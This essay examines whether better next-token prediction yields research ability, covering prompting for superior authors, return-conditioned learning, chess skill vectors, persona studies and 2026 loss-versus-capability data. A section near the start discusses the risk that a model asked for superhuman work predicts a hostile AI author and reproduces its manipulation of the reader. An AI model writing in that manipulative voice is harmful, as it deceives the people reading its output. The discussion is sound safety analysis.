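janus has another objection, which applies to models of limited ability. Asking for an article from 2,000 years in the future is probably a poor way to solve a hard problem, because a finished article doesn't present its steps in the order that would best help someone find the answer. It would be better to have the model predict somebody working on the problem. This agrees with the theoretical result that written reasoning helps only if it comes before the answer.

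### When the likeliest author is another AI

The better the requested work, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would probably have been human grandmasters, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. The same shift is happening in mathematical research.

The user may want an AI author, but Hubinger and colleagues worry that the AI could have bad aims. If a model predicts that such an AI wrote the text, it will try to write what that AI would write, including attempts to manipulate the reader. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't very intelligent. They point out that it would also be unwise to trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

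Suppose that a model gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the alignment problem within a year. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful hostile AI already exists and would publish a fake solution. If the heading announces a solution dated a year from now, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) = 91%

Asking for less in each prompt reduces the danger. Suppose that the problem splits into four parts, and that people have a 1 in 10 chance of solving each part within the year. If the user asks about each part separately, the probability of a hostile author is about 1% each time. If the user instead pastes each solution into the next prompt, the text eventually shows people solving all four parts in a year. That again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the probability of a hostile author goes back to 91%. The risk from separate requests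 still adds up. If the 1% chances are independent, the user should expect a hostile author about once in every 100 samples.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several other remedies:

- The user could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, so that nobody can build new AI systems. This doesn't rule out a hostile AI that already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster.
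- The developer could train the model only on text from before powerful AI, which means giving up a lot of useful data.
- The developer could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
- The user could accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues think this would cover very little of what people want from AI, and that the checking might have flaws.

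They conclude that careful prompting might safely get work as good as any conceivable group of people could produce. If prompted for better work than that, the model would almost certainly predict an AI author.

The severity of the danger depends on the probability that an accurate model would assign to hostile AI. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post that followed earlier ones by Adam Jermyn and Johannes Treutlein, called the risk of a manipulative simulation "currently very low". It argued for accepting some of that risk to reduce more likely dangers, such as running out of time to solve the alignment problem. That judgement concerned 2022 models, and a more capable model could write more convincing manipulative text.

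### Asking for success

A user can also prompt for a good result instead of a superior author, for example by starting with "The following method worked". Some reinforcement learning researchers do something similar when they train a model on records of actions and the total score each record achieved, then have it predict the actions in a high-scoring record. janus cites one such system, the Decision Transformer, as evidence that a predictor can outperform the behaviour it learned from.

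Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed when this method finds the best actions. Let β(a) be how often action a appears in the records, and let g be the requested score. With unlimited data, the model chooses a with probability

β(a) × P(g | a) / P(g)

A model asked for a success can therefore be as likely to choose a common method that sometimes succeeds by luck as a rare method that usually works. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that 10% of laboratories use a good method that succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest use a poor method that succeeds 10% of the time. Each method accounts for half of all successes, so the model chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, which is better than the average laboratory (18%) but worse than the good method (90%). The model's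 predictions contain enough information to do better, because a planning rule that compared the two success rates would always choose the good method.

Repeated success is stronger evidence of skill than a single success. If each laboratory always uses one method, and the user asks for a laboratory that has succeeded twice in a row, the probability that it uses the good method rises from 50% to 90%. A user is therefore better off naming an author with a long record of good work than one with a single spectacular result.

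Prompting a model for too high a score can lower the score it gets. Suppose half of all researchers use a method that always scores 0.99, and the rest use one that scores 1 once in 100 tries and 0 otherwise. Only the second method ever scores 1, so a model prompted for a score of 1 always uses it and averages 0.01.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a general guarantee. Let α be the smallest chance, from any starting point, that a record achieves the requested score. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and let H be the number of steps, each worth at most one point. If the model reduces its target by the points it has already scored, its average score falls short of the requested one by at most

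ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For a ten-step task with ε at 1 in 10,000 and α at 1 in 100, the shortfall is at most about one point out of ten. If only one record in 1,000 achieves the requested score, the limit rises to about ten points, which is the full range and so guarantees nothing. If luck plays no part and the best possible score appears in the records, asking for that score gives the best possible behaviour.

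Proofs satisfy the condition about luck, because a valid step is valid every time. But the records contain no proofs of unproved theorems, so the guarantee doesn't cover the proofs people most want. Experiments often depend on luck, and great discoveries are also rare.

The method also has trouble combining partial successes. If one laboratory chose an excellent drug but ran a bad trial, and another chose a useless drug but ran an excellent trial, neither record shows the whole project going well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the method can't generally join the good parts of different records, even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, which involves no luck, the number of records needed for a task of H steps grows like 10^(H/2), or ten billion for 20 steps.

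These results assume that the model reproduces the frequencies in its records. An ideal reasoner who understood why the excellent drug worked could predict that an excellent trial of it would probably succeed, even if nobody had run one.

### Chess players and expert personas

Karvonen (2024) tested a direct way of asking for a better author in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Karvonen trained two small transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games, which left out the players' ratings. A simple classifier trained on the larger model's internal activity could still tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for one trained on an untrained network's activity. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill because doing so helps to predict their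 moves.

Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this difference, called a skill vector, to the model's activity while it played raised its estimate of the players' skill. This works like a heading that announces a strong player, but without the risk that the model continues the text as if the heading were a joke.

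The table gives each model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. Some games began with 20 random moves.

| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
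| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, the larger model won 2.6 times as often with the skill vector as without it. Karvonen found that the classifier labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as played by weak players, which likely explains the gain. The model had apparently been predicting bad moves because the game looked like one between bad players, and the skill vector restored some of the ability it wasn't using.

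From the normal starting position, the larger model gained less than 3 percentage points. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training games was already better than the model, so it had little room to improve by predicting a stronger player. Sampling at a low temperature improves play in a different way from the skill vector, by averaging out the players' unrelated mistakes.

Studies of personas (instructions such as "You are a lawyer") have mostly found no benefit on factual questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions with models from four families. None did significantly better than using no persona. Choosing the best persona for each question afterwards raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking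 one at random. The improvement from choosing afterwards is weak evidence that any persona helped, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some persona will usually get the right answer by luck if the personas change the answers at all.

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used harder questions, including 198 at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry. They ran each prompt 25 times per question on six models. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert didn't reliably help, even when the expertise matched the question. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did modestly better with five expert personas on one of the two sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when told it was an expert in a different subject.

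Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered accuracy. In another odd exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the PhD-level questions when prompted as a confused young child. But the pattern resembles the chess results from the normal starting position, where subtracting skill hurt play much more than adding skill helped. It also fits janus's limit, that a model can easily predict someone less capable than itself but can't use knowledge it doesn't have.

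These studies are a limited test of the original proposal because they used models that developers had already trained to give helpful answers. Basil and colleagues began their standard prompt by calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", so they were comparing one superior author with another. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". Describing a capable author can help a base model more, because without that description the model might continue a question as a confused forum user would.

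Exam questions are also a poor substitute for research. The LabBench tests were closer to it, and one-sentence hints were enough for GPT-6 Astra to correct its decisions in them, probably by drawing out knowledge it already had. But whoever wrote the hints had to know which principle of experimental design mattered. A heading with a famous scientist's name doesn't include that information, so the model has to work out the principle itself.

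Historical models could provide a more direct test. Researchers could prompt a model trained on text up to 1911 with the heading of a 1915 paper on gravity, then compare its output with the same number of samples from a plain question. If correct equations appeared in both sets but more often after the heading, the heading would have drawn out an ability that the model already had. If they appeared in neither, the model might be unable to find the theory, or the date might have led it to write science fiction.

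## Frontier models: prediction loss set against research results

Historical models are weak predictors, so their failures are little evidence about what better predictors could do. The leading models of 2026 predict text far better and have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses, which AI companies usually keep secret. Anyone can now compare progress in prediction with progress in research, but the comparison is hard to interpret because both companies also gave their models more reinforcement learning over the same years.

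### OpenAI's losses on its own code

Pachocki reported how well OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The code is private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it during training. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of the GPT-4.5 team joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level of loss. The second column of the table is e raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens.

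| Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the right token | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A 2026 model | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | None yet | Unknown |

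The difference between 40% and 47% builds up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.15 nats per token makes the real text about 10^65 times as probable, so even a difference that looks small on each token could separate a chatbot from a system that solves open problems.

Pachocki concedes that loss is a limited measure. Developers test their models on different text, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any practical task. Letting a model reason step by step can greatly improve its answers without changing its loss. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the code, and Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring very large gains as models approach it.

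Uncertainty about the irreducible loss matters most for the argument about perfect prediction. If the irreducible loss is 0.3 nats, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of GPT-4's reducible loss, and 0.46 nats remain. If it is 0.65 nats, the same fall removed 58%, and only 0.11 nats remain.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The paper was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, and finds no matching change in general measures of ability.

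The shape of OpenAI's curve may partly reflect how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't allow for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The same total loss gives a higher loss per token when the text is split into fewer tokens, so a better model could appear no better. For example, a total loss of 910 nats on a file is 0.91 per token if the file contains 1,000 tokens, but 0.96 if it contains 950.

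The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that recent models predict code better because developers now concentrate on code in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. Models that predicted one kind of text well tended to predict the others well too, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

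### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds.

Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On the original index, Epoch AI found that the best score among models that answer without long reasoning rose by 6 points a year. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post.

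| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than two and a half years. GPT-4.5 predicts the code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

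Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, each company uses its own test data and units, so 0.279 doesn't mean that Claude predicts better than GPT-4o.)

In 2026, loss and ability mostly improved together at Anthropic. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and an unreleased model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. One exception is an unreleased model from August, which has a lower loss than September's Claude Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower.

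According to Faisal, Kaplan wrote that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum level of ability but no maximum. This fits the argument about perfect prediction quite well, because the argument is that good enough prediction is sufficient for research ability, not that it is necessary. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 shows that models can gain ability by means other than better prediction. To refute the argument, a critic would need a model that predicted almost perfectly and still couldn't do research.

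The same table gives some evidence that prediction matters. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without the training in long reasoning that it gave o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. The two models' training may have differed in other ways, so better prediction may not explain all 10 points.

### What later training adds

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in 2024, explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to think productively in writing before answering. o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. Pachocki's chart covers only base models, so neither the added training nor the added thinking time could change the loss it shows.

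Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access the knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply that knowledge. Pachocki similarly thinks that GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning led to OpenAI's reasoning models. If they are right, o1's high score still depends on what its base model learned from prediction. The experiments that sampled base models hundreds of times partly support this.

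However, it can be hard to tell whether a base model already has an ability. Suppose that a proof needs 20 unusual steps and that the base model takes each one 10% of the time. It would write the whole proof once in 10^20 attempts on average. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts. Before that training, nobody would have seen the model complete the proof, even though it could already take every step.

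The timing of progress gives some idea of how much later training contributed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later.

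OpenAI's prediction losses support this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's base model predicted the code only slightly better than GPT-4's had nearly three years earlier, so most of the progress between them must have come from something other than better prediction. The evidence from Anthropic is less clear, because its models' losses also fell sharply in 2026.

Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions by fitting a formula that estimates an open reasoning model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have happened without improvement in text prediction.

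This calculation assumes that the two contributions are additive. They may instead depend on each other, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a better base model produces more of them. In that case, the progress can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that loss and index scores can also diverge because models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. This skill often raises benchmark scores, but base-model loss doesn't measure it.

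Lower loss seems to improve what a model can do without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two are strongly related. Yudkowsky's examples would lead us to expect this, because a base model has to predict the factors of a number without room to write out the division.

### Proofs and calculations in 2026

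In November 2026 a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the system was running an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

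OpenAI has produced proofs in larger numbers. In August it published ten, each with a version that Lean could check. Willison (2026) noted that each cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Lean certificates cover 42% of the results. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal.

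Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most were general proofs, which require an argument that covers every case. The problems were open, so the model can't have copied the solutions from a textbook. Training on human writing therefore doesn't limit a system to results that people already have, at least when developers add reinforcement learning.

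The published proofs also leave out much of the process behind them, as human papers do. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

Results in theoretical physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. The graders at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes were in the human solutions. As with a proof, the starting assumptions determine the answer to such a calculation, and a physicist had already decided what to calculate.

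AI research covers more of the research process, because it also involves deciding what to try next. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Most experiments in this field run on computers, so an AI system can carry them out as well as plan them.

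### Research tasks without an answer key

Current systems do worse when nobody has reduced the work to a precise question. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

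On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and chose their own output over better work by people. Most of these faults concern choosing what to do and judging the result. An average score can hide how serious they are. A report that gets 82% of the marks may be useless if the missing 18% is the main finding, just as a model can have a low average loss and still get the one important token wrong.

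Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks are easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times the length that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length that Google found. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier.

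In the sciences more broadly, AI seems to have sped up thinking more than testing. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

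Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8. If AI raises these numbers to 20 and 10, the laboratory tests more ideas, but its backlog grows by 10 a month instead of 2. A much better predictor could help by identifying the hypotheses least worth testing.

### Why the record cannot isolate prediction

In 2025 an OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. Willison quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who called it "a next-word prediction machine". That accurately describes how the model produces its output, one token at a time. But OpenAI had also trained the model with reinforcement learning, and after such training a model's probabilities are no longer estimates of what people would write.

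In the earlier example of the school exercise books, a good predictor gives the wrong answer to 47 + 38 a probability of about 30%. A model that a developer has rewarded for correct sums gives nearly all the probability to the right answer, which makes it better at arithmetic but worse at predicting the books. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

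The systems behind the proofs of 2026 are therefore not pure predictors of text. We can't conclude from their successes that prediction alone is enough for research, or from their failures on Epoch AI's tasks that a better predictor would fail.

OpenAI's published losses are also for code, and a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting the results of a biology experiment. Ivanov's finding that losses on code and web pages are correlated makes this less likely. But both losses are averages, and if only one token in 100,000 depends on a research insight, the average barely reflects how well a model predicts those tokens.

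A further problem is that AI's clearest successes come in fields where people can check answers easily. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields because developers can reward correct answers automatically, and success is also easiest to recognise there. The proof assistant Lean can reject a faulty proof at once, whereas it may take years to find out that a research question was a poor choice. AI may therefore be better at mathematics than at choosing questions, or its good choices may take longer to recognise.

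Progress on a test may depend heavily on what training focuses on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, except on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

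Models might be weak at choosing research questions for the same reason, or because human writing contains too little information about how researchers choose them. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons between methods, it became much better at judging which of two methods would work. Training can therefore improve some research judgement when results have been recorded. But the experiment doesn't show how much of that judgement the model already had and how much it learned from the outcomes.

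A company could better separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning by giving the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses. It could also sample proofs of open problems directly from a base model and check them in Lean. A correct proof would be strong evidence that the model had learned to find it from prediction alone. Failure would be ambiguous, because the model might be able to find a correct proof but predict the flawed one a crank would write.
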